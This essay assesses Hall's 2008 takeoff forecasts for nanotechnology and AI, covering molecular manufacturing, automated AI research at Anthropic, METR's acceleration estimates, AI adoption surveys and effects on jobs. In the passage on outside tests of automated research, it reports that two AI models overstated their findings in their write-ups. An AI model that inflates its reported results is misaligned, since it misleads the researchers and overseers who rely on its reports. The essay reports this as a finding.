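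This makes market forecasts hard to score. The essay on nanotechnology and AI cites a 2002 projection from a US standards agency that the market would exceed $1 trillion by 2015. Chip sales in 2015 were about $335 billion. The total easily passes $1 trillion if it includes the full price of every phone and computer containing a chip, but falls far short if it includes only new nanoscale materials.

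Chips do pass the productivity test for economic takeoff, but Hall already counts that success under computers in his table, so counting it under nanotechnology too would be double counting. The products Hall listed for nanotechnology have not arrived. For example, single carbon nanotubes are extremely strong, but materials made from many of them are much weaker, and manufacturers mostly use nanotubes as additives, as in battery electrodes.

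### Was the core neglected or too hard?

Hall thought nanotechnology had repeated AI's mistake of turning from its central problem to applications. Nanotechnology's central problem was to build productive machinery with atomic precision. In Hall's account, this goal fell out of favour, and its critics claimed they could get the same results by a shorter route. The resulting products were useful but, like satellite-navigation units, didn't help anyone build the next machine.

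Drexler similarly writes in the later edition of *Engines of Creation* that molecular manufacturing became taboo in the United States for a decade because the public had misunderstood the self-copying assemblers. Smalley did worry that frightening stories would cost the field public support. The 2006 review committee wanted experiments before it would judge the idea, but researchers struggled to get money for experiments on an idea their colleagues considered impossible.

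The essay on nanotechnology and AI takes the opposite view, arguing that the picture of tiny mechanical factories was wrong because surfaces and quantum effects dominate at the nanoscale. It concludes that engineers do better by controlling the conditions in which structures form than by placing atoms. Its author sided with Drexler at first, while studying nanotechnology in India, but gradually came to think that Smalley had a point. American programmes spent up to $45 billion on nanotechnology after 2001, and the useful products came from chemistry.

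The commercial part of that argument is convincing. Chemists can make enormous numbers of identical particles in one batch, and they could sell each improvement as it came. The physical part is weaker now that CBN has shown that mechanical placement works for at least a few reactions. Supporters of mechanical placement also need not believe that it will always be the best method. Allis, who worked on molecular manufacturing, said in 2007 that other approaches might be better for many products.

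CBN's history gives some support to both sides. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company, a security printer, funded it, which fits Hall's complaint that the main nanotechnology programmes had lost interest. With patient funding, the team achieved something critics had doubted. But Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* traces the experiments to more than two decades of theory by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, and Freitas has led a CBN venture since 2017. After about nine years, a team with more than 40 members could place 18 atoms. More money might well have brought this result forward by a decade, but funding alone is much less likely to have produced a nanofactory by now.

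### Scoring Hall's forecast

Hall forecast that the autogenous loop would close in AI "sometime in the next decade" and in nanotechnology in the decade after that. The essay is undated, but Hall almost certainly wrote it in December 2008. In it, Hall asks for donations by 31 December and says that a conference series on AGI, which began in March 2008, is entering its second year. The Foresight Institute also lists the essay next to its notice of the November 2008 death of Arthur Kantrowitz, an adviser.

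Counting from then, the loop should close in AI by the end of 2018 and in nanotechnology between 2019 and 2028. The nanotechnology forecast has two years left, but it will almost certainly fail. In that time, molecular tools would have to progress from placing one element to making complete tools, and then to making the machinery that moves them. If Hall meant the second decade to start only when the loop closed in AI, the deadline could be later, but the forecast would then give no fixed date for nanotechnology.

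Hall also predicted that the 2010s would be a decade of experimentation with desktop fabricators, small machines that make objects from digital designs, as the 1980s had been for personal computers. This was roughly right, since cheap 3D printers spread among hobbyists, though far fewer people bought them than had bought computers. Hall also saw a "fairly straightforward path" from these machines to nanofactories, but no such path has appeared. A typical home printer lays down plastic in layers about a tenth of a millimetre thick, hundreds of thousands of times the width of an atom, and better printers have not led to machines that place molecules.

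A more realistic sign of progress before the end of 2028 would be CBN's tools building one working copy of a tool molecule that could itself place a pair of carbon atoms.

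## Has AI reached technical takeoff?

Hall names "self-improving software" as AI's technical takeoff. The test is whether software can build better software, much as the test for molecular tools was whether one could build another. In late 2026, AI writes most of the code at one leading developer and runs many of its experiments, but people still set the goals and supervise the work, so AI has only partly met Hall's test. By the broader definition, a working version that engineers can steadily improve, AI probably reached technical takeoff around 2020, with large language models.

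### A program that learns and extends itself

The idea of self-improving AI is as old as the field. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing estimated that sixty programmers as fast as himself could write an intelligent program, about a billion digits long, in fifty years. He suggested instead writing a much simpler program, a "child machine", and teaching it the rest. In 1955 the proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, listed self-improvement among seven problems to study. Hall (2007) recounts both episodes in *Self-improving AI* and adds that half a century of attempts had failed.

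A year earlier, in *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, Hall had thought the "key watershed" would be a program that "learns and extends itself". Programmers could already make software expert in any well-defined field, but they had to build in the expertise themselves. Hall later used chess to explain the difference. We call a good human player intelligent because they learned the game, whereas programmers worked out the chess program's skill and built it in.

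Learning and self-extension are separate requirements. A spam filter learns from every message someone marks as junk, but this doesn't make it better at learning. A program extends itself only if its gains help it, or its successor, make further gains.

### Why learning programs ran out of steam

Many AI researchers thought that unlimited self-improvement was impossible, and called the belief in it the *bootstrap fallacy*. They had good evidence from Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko, which searched for new concepts and rules and came closest to the kind of learning Hall wanted. Both seemed to work well at first and then stalled. As such a program builds more complicated structures, it has more possible next steps to search through, and eventually it can't find the useful ones.

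Hall gives two more arguments on the sceptics' side. The first is that chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build a chimpanzee-level AI, and people don't become exponentially cleverer either. The second concerns *inductive bias*, the assumptions a learner makes about which patterns are likely. A program that assumes every relationship is a straight line can learn one from two points but will never learn a curve. A program that assumes almost nothing could learn either, but would need too many examples to be useful on a hard problem. Any practical learner would therefore be limited to the kinds of problem that suit its assumptions.

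Hall's counterexample to the stalling problem is evolution, which also searches for new structures. Its search should have become unmanageable once it had produced single cells, but it went on to produce animals. Hall infers that some technique keeps the search manageable and that programmers might copy it. The inference is reasonable, but evolution took billions of years, so it provides little evidence about whether anyone could do this quickly.

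### The argument from the scientific community

Hall found a different argument the most convincing. It has four steps, the last of which he leaves mostly implicit:

1. A single scientist has a limited memory, a limited lifespan and fixed habits of thought, but there seems to be no limit to what the scientific community can learn.
2. Engineers can build a machine as intelligent as a research scientist.
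3. If they can build one, they can build many and have them work together as scientists do.
4. That community of machines could study how to build better AI.

It follows that machines could improve themselves without limit. Hall first wrote of "human-level" machines but then raised the requirement to the level of research scientists, which he put at an IQ of about 140. A faster machine of average intelligence might just get a lot of work done. Hall expected a takeoff to be slower than other writers feared because it would need a community of research-level machines.

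The first step is an extrapolation from the fact that science has not stopped so far. But the number of scientists has grown enormously, and new discoveries may need more and more work, so a community could keep learning forever but eventually do so very slowly.

The third step is weaker, because Hall's answer to the problem of inductive bias depends on scientists being different from one another. Individuals often start from the wrong assumptions, but a community tries many, and sometimes a maverick is right. Hall's example is Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift when the orthodox view was against it. A thousand copies of one AI model would share most of their assumptions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering in August 2026, according to *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani,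 2026). A large scientific field has about that many workers, but if the agents run on a few closely related models, they are much less varied than the scientists in such a field.

Scientists also learn from experiments, so a community of machines would need laboratories. For AI research, that mostly means computing power.

Despite these gaps, the argument is enough to refute the claim that self-improvement is impossible in principle. The human scientific community already improves its own methods and instruments, and computers have helped it do so for decades. The practical question is how much of the work of improving AI still depends on people.

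### How far has self-improvement gone?

| What the software does | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Learns from data | Routine for decades |
| Writes its successors' code | Over 90% of code contributions at Anthropic in September |
| Conducts AI research under human direction | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August |
| Conducts AI research alone | Not yet for the most important parts of training |

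**Learning from data** came early. Training adjusts a neural network's many numerical weights until its outputs fit the examples. The roboticist Rodney Brooks traces the first computational models of neurons to 1943 and the dominant variety to 1960. But learning from data meets only half of Hall's description, because people still had to design each new network.

**Writing code** is where AI has gone furthest in building its successors. Anthropic said in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In June the figure was 80%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

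The amount of code has grown even more. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. In the third quarter, according to the company's filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

Research has not sped up nearly that much, because coding is only part of it. If research output depends equally on code and on everything else, and only the code increases, a standard economic model implies that eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, tried several such models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree. The calculation also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, which is doubtful if agents write longer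 programs to do the same job.

**Directed research** is harder to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers regularly publish how much of their research AI performs. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. The share of work that Claude leads rose from almost nothing in February to 26% in August. A looser category, "collaboration", in which Claude does large chunks of the work under close direction, covers about 90%. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, which may make the same misjudgments as Claude.

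*When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) describes how people and Claude divide the work at Anthropic. In engineering, people supply the goal but no longer have to supply the method. In research, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment.

Choosing the experiment is a different skill, and Claude has been getting better at it too. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

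Two outside tests were less encouraging. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents two research questions with unpublished answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both sets of results. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups.

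These tests are compatible with Anthropic's figures because they measure something different. Anthropic counts tasks that Claude mostly completes under supervision, so a researcher can stop an agent that is chasing a bad idea or misreading a result. The tests measured whether the agents' finished research was good enough. Newer models might also do better. Two of them scored higher in Epoch AI's test, though neither fully solved the task. But they already knew about the human method, so we can't tell from their scores whether they could have invented it.

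**Research without people** is not yet possible. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Favaro and Clark define *recursive self-improvement* as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in June that "we are not there yet".

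*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the commentator Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's figures and found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027. That could happen, but the trend covers a short period, and the tasks left for people are probably the hardest to automate.

For now, AI development resembles a machine shop that needs fewer and fewer machinists. If people have to choose the experiments and check the results, the speed of the loop still depends on how fast they can do so. For that reason, Hall's formal definition of a self-replicating system is too generous here, as it was for 3D printers. It allows control to come from outside, so by that standard the loop has arguably closed already.

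### Is AI research getting faster?

If AI helps to build better AI, successive models should arrive or improve faster than before. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

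The public part of the evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was only 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

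Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR estimated an overall range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and stressed that the measure covers well-specified tasks. Faster progress on those tasks doesn't guarantee equally fast progress on work with vague goals.

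Anthropic's position has shifted in the same direction. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in August the company wrote in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

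Anthropic has since told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest rate the company had sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*) thinks the company has already crossed this threshold. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

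The result surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra argues that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

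The calculation starts from the two main sources of progress, more computing power for training and better algorithms. Suppose computing power used to supply a third of progress and still grows at its old rate. Algorithms then have to improve 2.5 times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress. If computing power used to supply half, they have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, partly because AI may not have caused the whole acceleration.

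Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays fixed, making discovery two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much work. Easy ideas also run out sooner when discovery is faster, which increases the work needed. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

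Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption about experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong reason to give them more computing power. He uses a model in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

Here *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the computing power available for research. If *C* stays the same, doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If *C* doubles, it takes twice as much labour, and labour accounts for only 55% of the gain. If *C* grows slightly more than that, labour's share falls below half, which is roughly where Tadepalli puts AI's contribution.

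METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. That doesn't settle the dispute, because Tadepalli's argument is about computing power for research. The dispute is also partly about how to assign credit. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips because AI had made those researchers more productive, AI deserves some credit for what the chips contributed.

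But the distinction matters for Hall's loop because chips are an outside input, like the imported parts in NASA's lunar factory. If chips produced half of the acceleration, AI can keep improving itself at the new pace only while someone keeps supplying more of them.

### Did technical takeoff come earlier?

None of Hall's six properties of technical takeoff mentions self-improvement, so by those criteria AI could have reached takeoff much earlier. The main candidates are deep learning in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and large language models in about 2020.

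In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto, AlexNet, won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. This proved the concept, and researchers soon abandoned rival methods. People gained experience with neural networks, technology companies invested money and hired the specialists, and better networks followed every year. AlexNet therefore marks the technical takeoff of machine learning. But it only sorted pictures into categories, and a different job needed a new network with its own training examples, so it didn't perform the essential function of general AI.

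In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, a neural network design that learns which parts of a passage are relevant to which others and can process them all at once. They first used it mainly for translation. Later AI systems depended on the transformer much as later steam engines depended on high pressure, but neither was yet the machine people wanted.

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, is a better candidate. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in a text, but with a few examples in the prompt it could also translate, do simple arithmetic and write short programs. That same year, OpenAI's researchers showed that language models improved predictably as their size, training data and computing power increased. Engineers now had a crude general system and knew how to make it better.

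The improvements have continued. Favaro and Clark measure them by how long a person would need for the software jobs a model can handle. The figure was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, roughly 90 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

A technical takeoff needs only a version that can be improved, so GPT-3 could qualify despite a serious limitation. Its weights stayed fixed after training, so it forgot whatever it had picked up from a prompt. A sceptic could say that this was not really learning, and Hall thought that the ability to learn skills was what made something intelligent. But the Wright Flyer was also very limited at first, and its longest flight on its first day lasted 59 seconds.

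This date also fits a pattern Brooks describes. He thinks new research ideas take ten to twenty years to produce solid laboratory demonstrations, and that a "gold rush" often follows, with major refinements every six months or so. Neural networks had a dominant type of artificial neuron by 1960, but their gold rush came half a century later.

I would therefore be inclined to date AI's technical takeoff to about 2020.

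That doesn't require self-improvement, just as the Wrights' aeroplane didn't have to build other aeroplanes. Hall's marker is still useful for showing whether progress has begun to lead to further progress, which seems to have happened at Anthropic only in the past year or so.

### Scoring Hall's AI forecasts

| Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Programs could learn expert skills for themselves | 2016 | Right, though Hall said only that it "could happen" |
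| The self-improvement loop closes in AI | 2018 | Wrong; only partly closed in 2026 |
| Early human-level AIs will be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers" | None | Wrong about programmers |
| Strong AI will most likely appear first in corporate management | None | Wrong so far |
| No "robot Einsteins" until after 2030 | 2030 | Wrong, at least in mathematics |

By 2016, programs from the AI company DeepMind had learned to play dozens of video games from the screen and the score alone. AI systems were much further from improving themselves. In 2017, Google had software that could design neural networks for recognising images, but it chose among building blocks that people had supplied. No AI system in 2018 wrote a significant part of its successor's code.

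The forecast was too early partly because Hall's estimate of the necessary computing power left out training. In 2006 he thought that a human-equivalent machine needed between 10 and 10,000 trillion operations a second, and that a million dollars would buy 1,000 trillion by 2010. Those figures are for running a mind, and training one takes far more computation. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would have taken Hall's million-dollar machine about ten years.

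The forecast about programmers failed because Hall assumed that automatic programming, one of the least developed parts of AI in 2007, would continue to lag. In a footnote he passed on the computer scientist Lou Steinberg's explanation that a program needed broad knowledge of the world to understand a short description of what someone wanted. Language models acquired much of that knowledge from text, which removed the obstacle. They could also learn from vast amounts of existing code, and a computer can quickly test whether new code works.

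The forecast about Einsteins was wrong in the other direction. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

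Hall's forecast, which ruled out machine genius before 2030, is hard to defend now that Claude and Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, because generations of the world's best mathematicians had failed to prove it. Hall's defenders could reply that Alpöge guided the approach until near the end, as Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), whereas Einstein chose his own questions and changed how physicists thought about space and time.

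Hall expected the loop to close well before machines could do work of this quality, but the reverse has happened. This is probably because mathematicians can check a Lean proof with little effort and with certainty, so an AI system can try many approaches and keep only what works. Testing a new training method requires expensive experiments, and the results can be ambiguous. In his argument from the scientific community, Hall treats research ability as a single level that a machine either reaches or doesn't, but AI has reached it in mathematics before reaching it in the study of AI.

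## Has AI reached economic takeoff?

AI has passed the easier tests of economic takeoff but not the harder ones. More than a billion people use it, and about a quarter of American firms do. But by mid-2026 it had not visibly raised national productivity, and economists still disagree about whether it has put many people out of work.

Hall's own standard for AI was easier. He listed four kinds of product, and at least two of them are now on sale.

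### Hall's four products

| Hall's marker | Position in late 2026 | Arrived? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-language interfaces | A billion users for Google's Gemini app alone | Yes |
| Robot cars | Driverless taxis in 15 American cities | Yes, on a small scale |
| Useful robots | Common in factories, where most repeat fixed movements | Partly |
| Robust, trainable AI | Easy to instruct, but fails at most freelance projects | Trainable, not yet robust |

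Natural-language interfaces, which let people use a computer in ordinary speech or writing, are the clearest success. Apple added the voice assistant Siri to its phones in 2011, the year after Hall's talk, but it could handle only a narrow range of requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in late 2022, could respond to almost anything. By October 2026 Google's rival app, Gemini, had reached a billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

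The leading self-driving car company is Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo operates in 15 American cities and gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. Bloomberg's estimates of its fleet add up to at least 3,600 cars, about a third of them in San Francisco (relayed in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

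Waymo's cars still account for only about 0.04% of driving in California. They covered 33.3 million miles there in the third quarter of 2026, while Californians drive roughly 80 billion miles in a quarter. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that 47.9% of Waymo's miles had no passenger, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Waymo's remote staff had to help a car about four times for every 100 rides.

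The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion that quarter on revenue of $372 million. Robot cars are at roughly the same stage as American airlines in the 1920s, except that the airlines relied on money from the Post Office and Waymo relies on investors.

"Useful robots" is a vague marker. Factories already had about a million industrial robots in 2010, so Hall presumably meant machines that could take on new jobs without weeks of programming. Such machines are still rare. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports relatively large gaps, in a survey of firms in four countries, between how many use robots and autonomous vehicles now and how many expect to in three years.

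The last marker is robust and trainable AI. AI is clearly trainable, since anyone can give a model a new job by describing it. It is harder to argue that AI is robust. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and judges count how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) introduced the test and reported that the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, by Anthropic's figures in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is a large rise in 13 months, but the model still fell short of the professional on most projects.

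### Why did the products arrive first?

Hall puts self-improving software before all four products. But Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and ChatGPT came out in 2022, while software can still only partly improve itself. Brian Wang, who applied Hall's phases to five other technologies in 2010, had already noticed that some of AI's economic markers were starting to appear early.

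Taken literally, this refutes the AI row of Hall's table. Hall treated learning and self-extension as parts of one breakthrough, but developers achieved learning without self-extension. They trained networks on enormous amounts of human writing and designed the improvements in each new version themselves.

The rest of the model may still hold, because Hall probably set the technical marker too high. If AI's technical takeoff came with GPT-3 in 2020, ChatGPT followed two years later, which fits the model's order of technical takeoff before economic takeoff. Robot cars need their own date for technical takeoff, since Waymo built its driving software separately. A car had driven itself around a 132-mile desert course by 2005, so the order is also correct for robot cars.

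Moving a marker after the event is usually suspicious, because anyone can rescue a failed sequence that way. But Hall's own six properties don't require self-improvement, which is an independent reason to move the marker here. He set a stricter standard for AI than for flight, and a lenient one for the economy, since a billion people can talk to an app without changing how much the world produces. Both choices made a reversal of the sequence more likely.

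The repaired model predicts less, though. Technical takeoff now requires only a working version that can be improved, so it will nearly always come before economic takeoff, because people won't keep buying a product that doesn't work. Hall's original claim was wrong about AI, but it was more interesting because it made a prediction that could fail.

The early products are also helping to pay for the self-improvement that was expected to come before them. Alphabet's capital spending was $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $24 billion a year earlier, and most of it went on AI infrastructure. Each successful AI product makes it easier to raise money for the next model, whereas Concorde's makers stopped improving it because it didn't sell.

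### How many people and firms use AI?

AI easily passes the first test of economic takeoff, profitable use. Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and AI services, brought in $30.71 billion in the third quarter, 103% more than a year earlier, and its operating profit tripled to $11.12 billion. Xinhua attributes the growth to businesses' demand for AI. Some of the customers, including Anthropic, are AI developers, so the revenue doesn't prove that the final users are better off. But many of those users keep paying, which is enough to pass this test.

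AI has also passed the sales-takeoff test. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) shows that the share of American businesses paying for AI jumped after ChatGPT's release and has risen steadily since, reaching more than half in September 2026.

Other surveys give very different figures. Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that they count different things. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The broadest American source is the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey of businesses. Kent Applied charts its results up to early October in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

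| Survey | Who it covers | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | American firms of all sizes | Any business use in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Ramp, a payments company | American firms in its transaction records | Paying for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| McKinsey, a consultancy | Employees of organisations in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one part of the business | Nearly 90% |

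Much of the difference comes from firm size. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, whereas most American firms are very small. Willison (2026) charts the Census figures by firm size in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* and finds that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that the 18% of firms using AI around the start of the year employed 32% of workers. Workers report even more use. In a survey cited in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), about 41% said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work.

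The Census survey is the best guide to the trend. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, notes that 3.7% of firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and about 10% did by late 2025. The bureau then broadened the question to cover AI in any part of the business, which immediately raised the figure to about 18%. By this broader measure, use rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% eleven months later. This was slightly faster than firms had planned. In the first months of 2026, only 20–23% expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

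AI has spread very fast by the standards researchers have applied to older technologies. Bento and Wilson count a technology's formative phase as over when 2.5% of potential users have adopted it, which took older technologies 22 years on average. More than 2.5% of American firms were using AI by September 2023, about three years after GPT-3 was released. Gross and colleagues call a technology widespread when it reaches 20% of its peak use, which took a median of 18 years from first sale. If every firm will eventually use AI, it passed that threshold in 2026, about six years after OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3.

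The comparison overstates AI adoption, however, because a firm counts as a user if it used AI at all in the past two weeks. By that rule, a steam-driven factory with one electric motor would have counted as electrified. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. If they get as much done in an hour with AI as in an hour and a half without it, they save 45 minutes a week, which is less than 2% of a 40-hour week.

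### Has AI changed jobs or output?

Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not changed employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. When the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment in the past six months, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI, 94.6% had reported no change.

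The same executives expect this to change. On average, they predict that over the next three years AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. That productivity gain is nearly half a percentage point a year, which is slightly more than steam contributed to British productivity growth at its peak and well above the tenth of a point that served as a minimum for steam. If their forecast holds for the whole economy, AI will pass the productivity test before 2030. The forecast is not strong evidence, because most of the executives have yet to see any gain, and their employees expect AI to increase employment by 0.5% rather than cut it.

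Economists have looked hardest for effects on young workers, because firms can stop hiring more easily than they can dismiss people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares employment since ChatGPT's release in the occupations where AI could do the most and the least of the work. It uses payroll records covering millions of Americans up to June 2026.

They found no widespread loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers arose mostly because firms hired fewer of them, rather than dismissing more. It appeared mainly in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, such as software development and customer service.

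The job market can be healthy despite a 19% gap because the group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4% of the jobs in the lab's closely related sample, and the most exposed fifth of occupations accounted for 38% of jobs. If young workers are spread across occupations in the same proportions as everyone else, the missing jobs are about 0.5% of the total.

It is less clear that AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen call their results descriptive, and acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education and that some of the trends began before generative AI. The finding hardest to reconcile with the AI explanation comes from a Danish study that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites. It found the same pattern by age, but no stronger in firms that encouraged employees to use AI. Another study attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work.

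*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines unemployment among new American graduates. They look for work in June, July and August, so if AI were closing off entry-level jobs, their unemployment should have jumped in the summer of 2026. It didn't rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. This was still true when the paper also counted graduates who wanted a job but had not been looking for one.

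Both results could be correct. Some graduates who would once have become programmers may have taken less exposed jobs, which would lower employment in programming without raising unemployment. That would be a real loss for them, although the effect on the economy would be small.

### The Takeoff Tracker

The hardest tests come from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Takeoff Tracker, since renamed the Transformation Tracker. It follows twelve American statistics that should rise if AI is replacing labour and speeding up growth, and compares the latest one-year average of each with simulated paths that assume no takeoff. The lab counts readings above the 95th percentile as strong evidence of takeoff, those from the 80th to the 95th as mild evidence, and lower ones as neutral or, if they are low enough, contradictory.

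In the reading of 1 July 2026, six indicators were neutral, four mild and two strong.

| Reading | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of national income; software and research as a share of fixed assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; total factor productivity growth; output per hour; capital's share of spending on electronics; the highest such share in any industry; energy consumption |
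| Contradictory | None |

Interest rates are on the list because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher interest. Rates were the only item that changed since the previous reading, when they were neutral.

Six of the twelve indicators have reached "mild" or higher. Even without a takeoff, two or three should do so by chance, since a fifth of the simulated paths do. But several of the six overlap, so they are not fully independent evidence. Stanford Digital Economy Lab also centres its simulated paths on each indicator's level in 2010, so an indicator that has risen steadily since then can score highly without any recent acceleration. Both of the strong readings come from upward trends that began well before ChatGPT.

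The neutral readings are more informative because they include all three measures of growth and productivity. The statistics could understate a gain because they miss some investment, as they did with computers, but nobody has shown that they are missing a large gain. Phil Trammell, an economist on the project, wrote in June that there was still "little evidence for a rapid wave of automation in the macroeconomic data".

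Two of the neutral indicators measure something close to Hall's autogeny. When someone buys a computer, part of the price pays workers at the manufacturer, its suppliers and their suppliers, and the rest goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software. If the owners' share reached 100%, machines would be making machines with no paid labour anywhere in the chain. In electronics, the industry that makes AI's chips, the owners' share is flat or falling slightly, so there is no sign that production needs less labour, even though AI may write most of the code at Anthropic.

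### Why better and cheaper AI isn't enough

AI's score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, but this improvement in capability has no effect on economic output until clients start buying AI's work. Whether that work is worth buying depends on how much it costs to find the failures.

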